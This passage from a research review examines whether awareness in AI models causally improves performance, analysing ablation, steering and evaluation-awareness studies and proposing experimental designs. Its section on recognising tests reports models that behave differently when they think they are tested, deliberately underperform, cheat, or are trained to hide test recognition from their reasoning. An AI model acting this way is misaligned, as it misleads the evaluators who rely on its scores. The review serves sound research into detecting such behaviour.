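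In mathematics, solutions in which the model changed course did worse by 18 points. Among attempts at the same problem, the gap was about 8 points, so harder problems explain more than half of it. A model may change course because its attempt is already failing, so the remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm.

If the changes of strategy came from a model noticing its own uncertainty, they should be more common when it is uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. When the model was more uncertain, it changed strategy more often in crosswords and Rush Hour, but less often in mathematics.

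They then ran the model on each question a second time, with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

The experimenters decided when the model reconsidered, so this is better causal evidence than a count of spontaneous changes. Repetition doesn't explain the gain, since a fresh attempt would on average score the same as the first. But the added sentence told the model both to reconsider and to think step by step, and thinking step by step can improve a model's mathematics even if it doesn't doubt an earlier answer. A second run with only the step-by-step instruction would show how much the instruction to reconsider added.

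The gains were larger on the questions where the model had been most uncertain, which suggests that self-knowledge could help by guiding when a model reflects. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a related pattern on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, where reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right. A model that could tell these cases apart would gain from reflecting selectively. Researchers could test this by using a model's own confidence to select which answers it reconsiders, and comparing the result with reconsidering the same number at random.

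## Removing a self-model or a social model from a network

Prompting or training a model to reconsider its answers changes how often it checks its work. Ablation, which disables part of a network, is a more direct test. If awareness supports performance, disabling the part that provides awareness should lower the model's score.

### What a removal can show

A network may get worse when it loses any part, so a lower score doesn't show what the missing part did. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of long calculations, and 70% after researchers disable a component that seems to monitor its errors. If disabling other components of the same size lowers the score to 71% on average, then nine of the ten points lost are general damage and only one is specific to self-monitoring.

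Some tasks are also more fragile than others. If a model without its error monitor fails at long calculations but can still name capital cities, the reason may be that recalling a capital is easier. Researchers can rule this out with a double dissociation, in which each of two removals impairs one task and spares the other. Disabling the error monitor would lower the score for calculations but not for capitals, and disabling a store of facts would do the reverse, a pattern that differences in fragility couldn't explain.

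An unchanged score can also mislead. Another component may have taken over the removed model's function, or the designers may have built the network so that removing the model couldn't affect the score.

### Agents without a self-model

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) builds small agents based on theories of consciousness, without claiming that the agents are conscious. Each agent moves around a grid and sees a noisy cue of one of two types. It reports the type by walking to one of two zones. On half of the trials it also states its confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Lower confidence neither wins nor loses a point.

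The agents have four main parts:

- An encoder and a memory of 64 units process what the agent sees.
- A workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each holds information for other parts of the network to use.
- The self-model reads the workspace, the memory, the agent's intended action and two measures of uncertainty. It summarises these 89 numbers.
- Two outputs produce the action and the confidence. The action output reads the workspace, and the confidence output reads only the self-model.

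Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that solves the task, and trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's answer would be right. Phua then replaced the self-model's summary with zeros, which had the following effect, averaged over 20 separately trained agents.

| | Self-model on | Self-model off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

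Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they don't report seeing. But both results follow from how the network was connected. The action output received no input from the self-model, so removing the self-model couldn't affect it, and the confidence output had no other source of information. Phua chose this design to keep accuracy intact. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can perform well without self-knowledge if its actions don't depend on it, but it doesn't show what happens if they do.

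Phua also describes the result as a double dissociation, but it is only a single one, because no removal harmed accuracy while leaving confidence intact. Disabling the workspace reduced the AUC to 0.49 and, in a separate memory task, reduced the share of fully correct trials from 99.5% to zero.

The betting rule also left little room for self-knowledge to improve the score. An agent that reports the likelier of two possible cues is right at least half the time, so on average it never loses points by betting. The intact agents declined only about 4% of bets. Even if all the answers they declined to bet on had been wrong, declining would have raised the average score only from 0.77 to about 0.81 points per bet.

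Phua could remove the self-model cleanly because it was a separate module. Ordinary language models have no module designed as a self-model, so researchers must first find the relevant representations, which may also serve other purposes.

### Removing what a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for a workspace in a language model. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They define the J-space as the set of states that a few of these patterns can produce together.

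For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The team then removed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. They tested the model on fourteen tasks.

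| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Score well below that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step reasoning, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same grade-school mathematics problems. The removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the lost working memory.

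General damage to the model doesn't explain these results well. The intact model got nearly all of the two-step questions right, so they weren't especially hard for it. Yet the heaviest removal cut its score on those questions almost to zero but barely changed its MMLU score.

The team also split the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", into a J-space part and a remainder that made up at least 85% of the variation. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder.

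But the J-space can hold any concept the model is working with, so it isn't a self-model. "Spider", for example, is information about the question. In Anthropic's summary, Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but the tests measured abilities such as two-step reasoning, not Claude's knowledge of itself. The losses show that such reasoning needs somewhere to keep intermediate results.

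The method could still test self-knowledge, because it can remove individual concepts. While Claude counted to five, "halfway" and "done" were active in its J-space, though it wrote neither word. Researchers could remove only concepts like these, which mark progress, during a long calculation. They could then compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing equally active concepts about the subject matter.

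This might miss some self-knowledge, because a model can use information without going through the J-space. The team gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude might also use information about its own errors without going through the J-space.

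### Removing parameters linked to theory of mind

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, is a large part of social awareness. Researchers disagree about whether language models have it, as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* notes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried to find the parameters that models rely on in false-belief stories like the one about Alice's toy.

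1. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase a model's errors on such stories.
2. They selected a tiny share of the most sensitive parameters.
3. They dropped those that were also among the most important for predicting ordinary web text.
4. They replaced each remaining parameter with the average of the unselected ones in the same part of the network.

The team tried changing up to 0.005% of each model's parameters and reported the share that lowered its score most, which probably exaggerates the losses somewhat. For Llama 3 8B that share was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of 8 billion parameters. Changing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most parameters matter little for any task. A better control would change parameters chosen for their importance to another skill, such as following a recipe.

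Wu and colleagues also tested the models on true-belief stories. In one type, Alice sees Bob move the toy, so she knows where it is. The table shows the average score for each kind of story, along with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

| Model | False-belief score | True-belief score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
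| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2 7B | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Average of 14 models | 40.9 → 32.2 | 62.7 → 50.0 | 9.79 → 10.75 |

On average, the true-belief scores fell by 12.7 points and the false-belief scores by 8.7. If these parameters served mainly to represent other minds, the false-belief scores should have fallen more, because a model can get a true-belief story right just by giving the toy's location. The false-belief scores fell further in only five of the 14 models, though some of the others had low scores to begin with and so had less room to fall.

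Three models lost 30 points or more on false-belief stories. The same three had the largest increases in perplexity, of 16% to 22%, although Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal. These models therefore lost language skill as well as social skill.

Other tests also suggest that the damage was broader. The altered models were worse at repeating a text word for word, especially a long one, and most of them scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary positional encoding, which these models use to represent word order. A model that loses track of order could get wrong whether Bob moved the toy before or after Alice left, even if its ability to reason about beliefs were intact. In Jamba, which lacks this encoding, the same procedure found no such parameters, and the average score rose slightly.

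The study later appeared in a journal as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. In an announcement by Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests that models use their ability to track positions to form internal "beliefs". If so, social awareness depends on a general language skill, and damage to position tracking could have lowered both social awareness and MMLU scores. The lower MMLU scores would then not be evidence that social awareness supports other abilities.

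Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *On Emergent Social World Models* that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If the two share mechanisms, it may be impossible to remove one without the other.

Researchers could test how separable social awareness is by adding stories about outdated photographs. Someone photographs a toy in a box, Bob moves the toy, and the model has to identify where the toy is in the photograph. The order of events matters just as much as in the story about Alice, but nobody has a false belief. A removal specific to social awareness would lower the model's accuracy on the Alice story but not on the photograph story. A double dissociation would also require a second removal that lowers accuracy only on the photograph story.

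### Adding a self-model

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did the reverse of an ablation. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort photographs into ten categories or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden layers. Training minimised a combined error:

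*total error* = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × average of (predicted activity − actual activity)²

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its own activity better or by making that activity easier to predict. For example, a network whose hidden units always stayed at zero could predict them perfectly.

As the team expected, self-prediction made the networks simpler. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used was lower. This estimate fell further as the team gave self-prediction more importance, except in a few small networks that failed to learn the digits.

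Accuracy rose slightly on film reviews but didn't improve on digits or photographs. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that the simplification may partly explain the gain, since simpler networks are less likely to memorise accidental details in their training data. If so, self-knowledge need not have contributed. The networks didn't use their self-predictions to classify, and standard methods that penalise large weights also simplify a network. To test whether self-prediction itself helps, the team would need to compare it with such a penalty, set to produce equally simple networks, or with a different extra task.

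Phua later found a larger apparent benefit by adding noise to the workspace during a memory task. In agents without a self-model, accuracy fell to 75% when the noise was about 4% as large as the normal signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even at 50% noise. But they were just as robust when Phua switched the self-model off and took the action output directly from the workspace, so they didn't need the self-model while performing the task.

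The benefit may have come from training, since only these agents had practised predicting their own success. In a pilot with five agents per condition, compressing the workspace in a similar way without that practice gave no such protection. Phua didn't test agents that practised predicting something else, so the extra training might have helped even if the agents had predicted something unrelated to themselves.

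Robots can use a self-model more directly, by predicting how their bodies will move and using those predictions to plan. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with learning movements directly. The advantage of a self-model grew with the number of independent ways a robot could move, which accounted for 90% of the variation. This suggests that self-models are most useful when a system is complicated and can consult its self-model before acting. But direct learning may simply work poorly for complicated bodies, which would also make the advantage grow.

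## Recognising a test: changes in score without changes in skill

A robot that consults a self-model may be able to do things it couldn't do otherwise. But evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that consists of recognising a test, can change a model's score without changing its skill. A model that recognises a test might check its work more often, answer more cautiously or refuse more requests, much as a driver might look in the mirrors more often when an examiner is in the car without having become better at driving.

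Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems when it checks its work and 70% when it doesn't. It checks half of its answers in ordinary use and 90% of them when it thinks it is taking a test. It scores 75% in ordinary use and 79% on the test. Awareness raises its score by four points, but the model can't do anything on the test that it couldn't do elsewhere. If users ask it to check every answer, it scores 80% in both settings.

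In this example, awareness improves performance but not capability. This would also distort comparisons between models. If newer models recognise more tests, some of their apparent progress on benchmarks could come from effort that they don't make in ordinary use. Awareness can also lower scores, or raise them through shortcuts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models deliberately scored below their ability, and other work in which they cheated by exploiting their knowledge that a task was a test.

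### How recognition relates to scale

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools.

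*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across Anthropic's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 across OpenAI's. Developers change model size, data and training between releases, so these rises don't show which of these changes matters.

The scores also depend on how researchers build the test. Every judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like ordinary use than those written by other models. Using the same questions for every judge, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's whole improvement. Agent sessions made up 44% of the ordinary transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so a judge could reach an AUC of about 0.60 just by labelling every chat a test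 and every agent session ordinary use.

Results from open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, differ on how evaluation awareness relates to model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, and found that evaluation awareness rose with size according to a power law.

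*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's AUC rose from 0.71 in the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly, their accuracy fell from 77% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

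The largest comparison suggests that training matters more than size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on 500 of the chat transcripts that Needham and colleagues had collected. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUC, while instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. General capability therefore explains at most part of why some open models recognise tests better than others.

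### Format or context

A model can recognise a test by understanding why someone is asking a question, or just by noticing that the question has four lettered options. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that larger models rely less on format. They studied six models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. One set of prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and the other mixed grade-school mathematics problems with real user conversations. The models classified each prompt as a test or ordinary use and explained their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by the kind of clue they cited.

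In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasoning concerned format or artificial-looking details such as invented websites. In the largest models, this share fell to about 60%, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and recognition of known benchmarks together rose to about 35%. Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger.

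These results are evidence of a shift away from format, but not necessarily towards context. A model can remember a question from a well-known benchmark without understanding why someone is asking it, so the share of reasoning about context must be below 35%. Singh and Chaudhary also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

They then tried to make the models reclassify 200 prompts as ordinary use. One method removed test-like wording, and the other was activation steering.

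| Model | Changed by editing | Changed by steering | Changed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |

Steering worked better in the two largest models, which may mean they represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more clearly. But editing the wording changed 40% to 48% of their classifications, so surface clues remained important.

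A stricter test has to vary format and purpose separately. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a set of prompts for this.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from standard benchmarks | Real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Real user requests |

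Nayan and colleagues gave these prompts to 32 of their models, and the best AUC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on the ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, whatever its origin.

That is strong evidence that these models rely on format, but the labels are debatable. If researchers rewrite a user's request as a multiple-choice question and give it to a model in an experiment, the model is right to call it a test. The opening line of a benchmark dialogue may also contain no clue to where it came from. A model with a low score might therefore still be able to recognise a test from better evidence.

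Models may also hold information that their answers don't reveal. When Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe on its activations kept an AUC of at least 0.98. On current evidence, surface format explains most of how small and medium-sized open models answer when asked whether they are taking a test. It is still unclear whether this is true of the leading commercial models, because *EvalDetectBench* doesn't vary format and purpose separately.

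### Changing what a model believes about its situation

To find out what recognition does, researchers have to change it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) made recognition easier to observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the marker "§" in its answer whenever it classified its situation as a test, using about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models, the X100 series, that behave this way. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the marker in its reasoning.

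The team then tried to change how often the marker appeared, either by adding a statement to the prompt about whether the model was in a test or by steering its activations. The table shows the percentage of answers with the marker. In every condition, the prompt also identified the model as an X100.

| Benchmark | No statement | "Test" | "Not a test" | "Deployment" | Steered towards test | Steered towards deployment |
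|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Explicitly telling the model whether it was being tested affected its use of the "§" marker much more than steering did. This may be because a model that has learned to add "§" during tests can follow that rule once it is told whether it is in one, without having to judge the situation for itself. When the prompt only described the setting as deployment, which doesn't rule out a test, steering towards deployment had a larger effect than the prompt on all 14 benchmarks that the team compared.

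Without a statement, the marker mostly followed format. It appeared on nearly every multiple-choice knowledge question but rarely on the harmful requests in safety tests. Across prompts, it was moderately correlated with the original model's remarks that something looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly negatively correlated with remarks about someone's intention to test the model (−0.09). This model is larger than any that Singh and Chaudhary studied, so size alone evidently doesn't stop a model from responding to format, although the added training may have strengthened the link.

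#### Steering that changes more than awareness

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to change evaluation awareness alone. The team paired programming questions with paragraphs written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The model was instructed to add type hints (optional notes about the kinds of data in a program) if it suspected a test. The team measured evaluation awareness by how well the model's use of type hints separated the two styles.

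They then steered GPT-OSS-20B with two groups of internal features. One group related to sycophancy, including thoughts about what evaluators want and how they will rate an answer. The other related to scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals through deception, and included thoughts about getting caught. Steering with either group raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Training on sycophantic answers also raised it significantly in three of four models.

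Baek and colleagues conclude that these methods can't distinguish sycophancy from scheming as the source of a model's behaviour during tests. This matters here because steering may make a model more sycophantic as well as more aware. If its test score then rose, sycophancy could be the cause. Even without any increase in awareness, greater sycophancy could raise the awareness measured by a manipulation check based on type hints, because the model may follow the instruction about those hints more carefully.

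### What recognition does to scores

Most experiments that vary recognition measure safety behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the introduction said a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both statements may have lowered compliance by making the request seem more serious, so the first drop may not be an effect of observation.

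When the team steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "test", the model complied with more harmful requests, whereas mentioning a grader had reduced compliance on average. Steering moved the compliance rate by 7.5 points in either direction, and random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. Two interventions aimed at the same belief can therefore change behaviour in opposite directions, at least in different sets of models.

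The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of capabilities than when it described a test of safety. Inserting such descriptions into the reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of several open models and found small effects at most.

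Ordinary accuracy has received much less attention. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems with a test-like prompt and a casual one. The test-like prompt lengthened the reasoning by about 300 characters or more. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and by 12 at the high one, which is one and six more correct answers out of the 50 in each condition.

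Even if the larger gain is real, recognising the test may not have caused it. The test-like prompt asked the model to show its steps, which can improve maths performance by itself, while the casual prompt asked only for the answer. Ahmed and colleagues also inferred awareness from longer reasoning, more cautious wording and changes in format, so they had no separate check that the model believed it was taking a test.

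Their programming tasks show more clearly that presentation can change without a change in skill. At the high reasoning setting, the test-like prompt raised the share of answers in the required format by 26 percentage points but didn't change the share that passed the checks on the repair itself. Scores would have risen on a benchmark that gave credit for format.

These papers also cite findings from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Those findings concern detection and safety behaviour, so the effect of recognition on capability scores remains largely untested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Baek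 and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed activity related to evaluation awareness.

Researchers could start with Donnelly's model. On MMLU, the two explicit statements moved the marker from 99.9% to 0.1% while the questions stayed the same, so researchers could compare the model's accuracy under each statement. If it did better when it treated the questions as a test, they could repeat the comparison with an instruction to check every answer. If the instruction closed the gap, that would suggest the gap came from a difference in effort; otherwise, it would need another explanation.

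## What the experiments share, where they differ, and a design that would separate the explanations

Most of the eight cases rule out few of the four causal structures. In the table, a result rules out a structure if that structure alone couldn't have produced the result.

| Case | Kind of awareness | What researchers varied | What they held fixed | Outcome | Structure excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
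| Pilots and operators | Situational | Mostly nothing; they compared operators | Differs between studies | Weak correlation with performance | Complete overlap of the measures |
| AwarenessBench | All four | Nothing; they compared 18 models | The questions | Larger and newer models tend to score higher | None |
| Training in self-knowledge | Metacognition | Rewards for accurate claims or confidence | The starting model | Sensitivity rose, often with little change in accuracy | Complete overlap of the measures |
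| Confidence steering | Metacognition | Internal activations | Weights, questions and prompt | Large change in abstention | None for accuracy |
| MAPR | Metacognition | An added prediction task | Starting model, problems and algorithm | Higher accuracy in mathematics | None, because the task also teaches mathematics |
| Self-checking | Metacognition | Examples of checking and backtracking | Starting model and later training | More improvement at a number puzzle | Common cause, and task training raising awareness, if checking counts as awareness |
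| Removing a self-model or social model | Self-awareness and social awareness | Parts of the network | The rest of the network | Confidence lost but accuracy kept in small agents; broad damage in language models | Complete overlap in the small agents; none in language models |
| Recognising a test | Situational | Prompts and activations | Weights | Changes in behaviour, little evidence on accuracy | None for accuracy |

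The strongest interventions didn't involve retraining the model between conditions, but researchers have mostly used them to study behaviour, such as how often a model abstains or marks a question as a test. Those results don't show whether the model would solve more problems. Where researchers did measure accuracy, their interventions usually also gave the model practice at the task.

Two studies came closer to separating awareness from skill. Gandhi and colleagues limited what a model could learn about the puzzle by giving it only wrong solutions, but comparing a sum with a target takes very little self-knowledge. ESMA greatly raised the smallest model's type-2 sensitivity, but the model had no chance to use its judgement while answering. The missing experiment would raise a model's self-knowledge without teaching it the task, let it use that knowledge while answering, and count its correct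 answers.

The cases also vary different things under the name of awareness. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which promotes it. Two people can have the same total and very different risks, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe a single intervention, even in a study with no confounding or random error. "Raise the AwarenessBench total" is ambiguous in the same way, because a model could gain four points by planning better or by recognising its own writing.

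The four kinds of awareness are moderately correlated across models. Li and colleagues report that the models' scores have a standard deviation of 6.8 to 9.6 within each kind and 6.5 for the total. If each kind had a standard deviation of about 8, the total's would be 8 if the four were perfectly correlated and 4 if they were uncorrelated. The reported 6.5 implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5. An experiment should therefore focus on one kind of awareness, and the rest of this section uses self-knowledge.

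### Interventions with side effects

In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines describes an ideal intervention as one that completely determines the factor it targets. If a coin flip decides who takes St John's wort and who takes a placebo, a patient's liking for herbal medicine no longer affects which one they get. Any association between the treatment and depression must then be due to the treatment, provided the coin flip can't affect depression in some other way.

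A non-specific, or "fat-handed", intervention also affects the outcome by another route. If that route runs through a third factor, researchers can sometimes measure the factor and compare cases where it is the same. For example, if awareness training also makes answers longer, they can compare answers of equal length. In Scheines's view, a direct effect on the outcome invalidates the inference. MAPR's concept reward comes close to this, because the obvious measure of how much mathematics the model learns from it is the model's accuracy, which is also the outcome.

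Suppose training raises *d′* by *α*, each unit of *d′* adds *β* points of accuracy, and the training adds another *γ* points through practice. In a linear model, accuracy rises by *αβ* + *γ*. Dividing this by the change in awareness gives

*estimated effect of awareness* = (*αβ* + *γ*) / *α* = *β* + *γ*/*α*

With no side effect, the ratio equals *β*, and Scheines shows that this holds even when a hidden common cause affects both factors. But suppose *α* is 0.5, *β* is 2 and *γ* is 3. Accuracy rises by 4 points, only 1 of which comes from awareness, but the ratio is 8 points per unit of *d′* instead of 2. The error is *γ*/*α*, so a given side effect distorts the estimate most when the intervention barely changes awareness.

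Researchers can estimate *γ* with an active control, a comparison model that gets the same practice without the self-knowledge. If the control gains 3 points and the model given both practice and self-knowledge gains 4, awareness contributed the remaining 1 point.

#### Hard and soft interventions

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish hard interventions, which replace all the usual causes of a factor, from soft ones, which add a new influence to the existing ones. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention on income, because their education still affects how much they earn. Eberhardt and Scheines cite Campbell's argument that hard interventions on mental states are impossible, since a new belief always depends partly on what the person already believes.

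Researchers can sometimes perform hard interventions on artificial networks. Phua, for example, replaced the self-model's output with zeros, regardless of what the agent would otherwise have computed. But training, steering and prompts are usually soft interventions, so a common cause such as model size can still affect both awareness and accuracy.

Soft interventions can reveal causal direction if researchers apply them independently to awareness and accuracy. Suppose researchers use separate random draws to assign models to awareness training and task training. Awareness training will change accuracy if awareness affects accuracy, and task training will change awareness if accuracy affects awareness. Eberhardt and Scheines show that this works for two factors even when they share a hidden cause.

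Their argument assumes that there is no feedback and that separate effects don't cancel out. Both assumptions may fail here. Mathematical skill and error-spotting may improve each other, and awareness training might add two right answers through better checking but lose two through excessive caution, leaving accuracy unchanged. Researchers should therefore measure both scores several times during training, and record checking and caution separately.

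In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, Eronen (2020) argues that psychological interventions typically change several things at once, and that psychologists can't reliably estimate what an intervention changed. He adds that an average effect across a group doesn't show what causes what in any one person. This last problem is smaller for language models, because researchers can train exact copies of a model in different ways.

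### Combining imperfect interventions

Researchers may not need one perfect intervention. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that several fallible methods can together give good evidence for a conclusion if they go wrong for different reasons. Agreement alone isn't enough, because the methods could share a mistake.

Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of a positive result if awareness improves accuracy, and a 40% chance if it doesn't, because side effects can also produce one. One positive result doubles the odds that awareness helps, so if the odds start even, the probability rises to 67%. Three positive results with independent errors multiply the odds by eight, which raises the probability to 89%. If the errors always occur together, the second and third results add no evidence, and the probability stays at 67%.

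MAPR and the training by Chen and colleagues both improved models' performance in mathematics, but they also gave the models extra feedback on mathematics problems. In both steering experiments on confidence, the vector may have changed the model's readiness to answer instead of its estimate of how likely it was to be right.

Whether two methods are independent depends on the question. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two brain-imaging techniques, one that tracks blood oxygen and one that tracks the currents between nerve cells. The techniques are fairly independent as measures of where the brain is active, but less so as evidence of what that activity is for, because both then rely on the same assumptions about which regions serve which functions. Likewise, training and steering may be independent ways to show that a model's confidence changes and still share an assumption about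 what "confidence" represents.

A stronger design would change one model's self-knowledge in three ways, by training it, by removing it, and by giving the model information about its own success rate. Each method has a different possible side effect. Training can add practice, removal can cause general damage, and the information may reveal how hard a question is. If all three changed the same accuracy score in the expected direction, no single side effect could easily explain the results.

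### Crossing awareness training with task training

The setup in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, with 16 solutions and 8 predictions for each problem, is a convenient starting point. Researchers would keep the prediction of the pass rate and drop the predictions of concepts and length. The model would have to give a single number with no written reasoning, because Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solve a problem when asked only whether they can.

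The most important control is a model trained to predict another model's pass rates instead of its own. It gets the same amount of practice and can learn just as much about which problems are generally hard. But different models tend to fail on much the same questions, so learning to predict another model's results on ordinary questions would also teach it a good deal about its own results.

One way around this is to give two copies of a model different knowledge. Researchers could invent 200 arithmetic operations, such as *a* ◇ *b* = 2*a* + *b*, and teach each copy an independently chosen random half. Both copies would then know about 50 of the operations, neither would know another 50, and each would know about 50 that the other didn't. A question such as "What is 3 ◇ 4?" doesn't reveal whether a particular copy has studied the operation. The random overlap matters because if each copy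 had learned exactly the operations that the other hadn't, it could predict the other's results by reversing its own.

The researchers would then make further copies and assign them to four groups.

| | Solutions rewarded for neat layout | Solutions rewarded for right answers |
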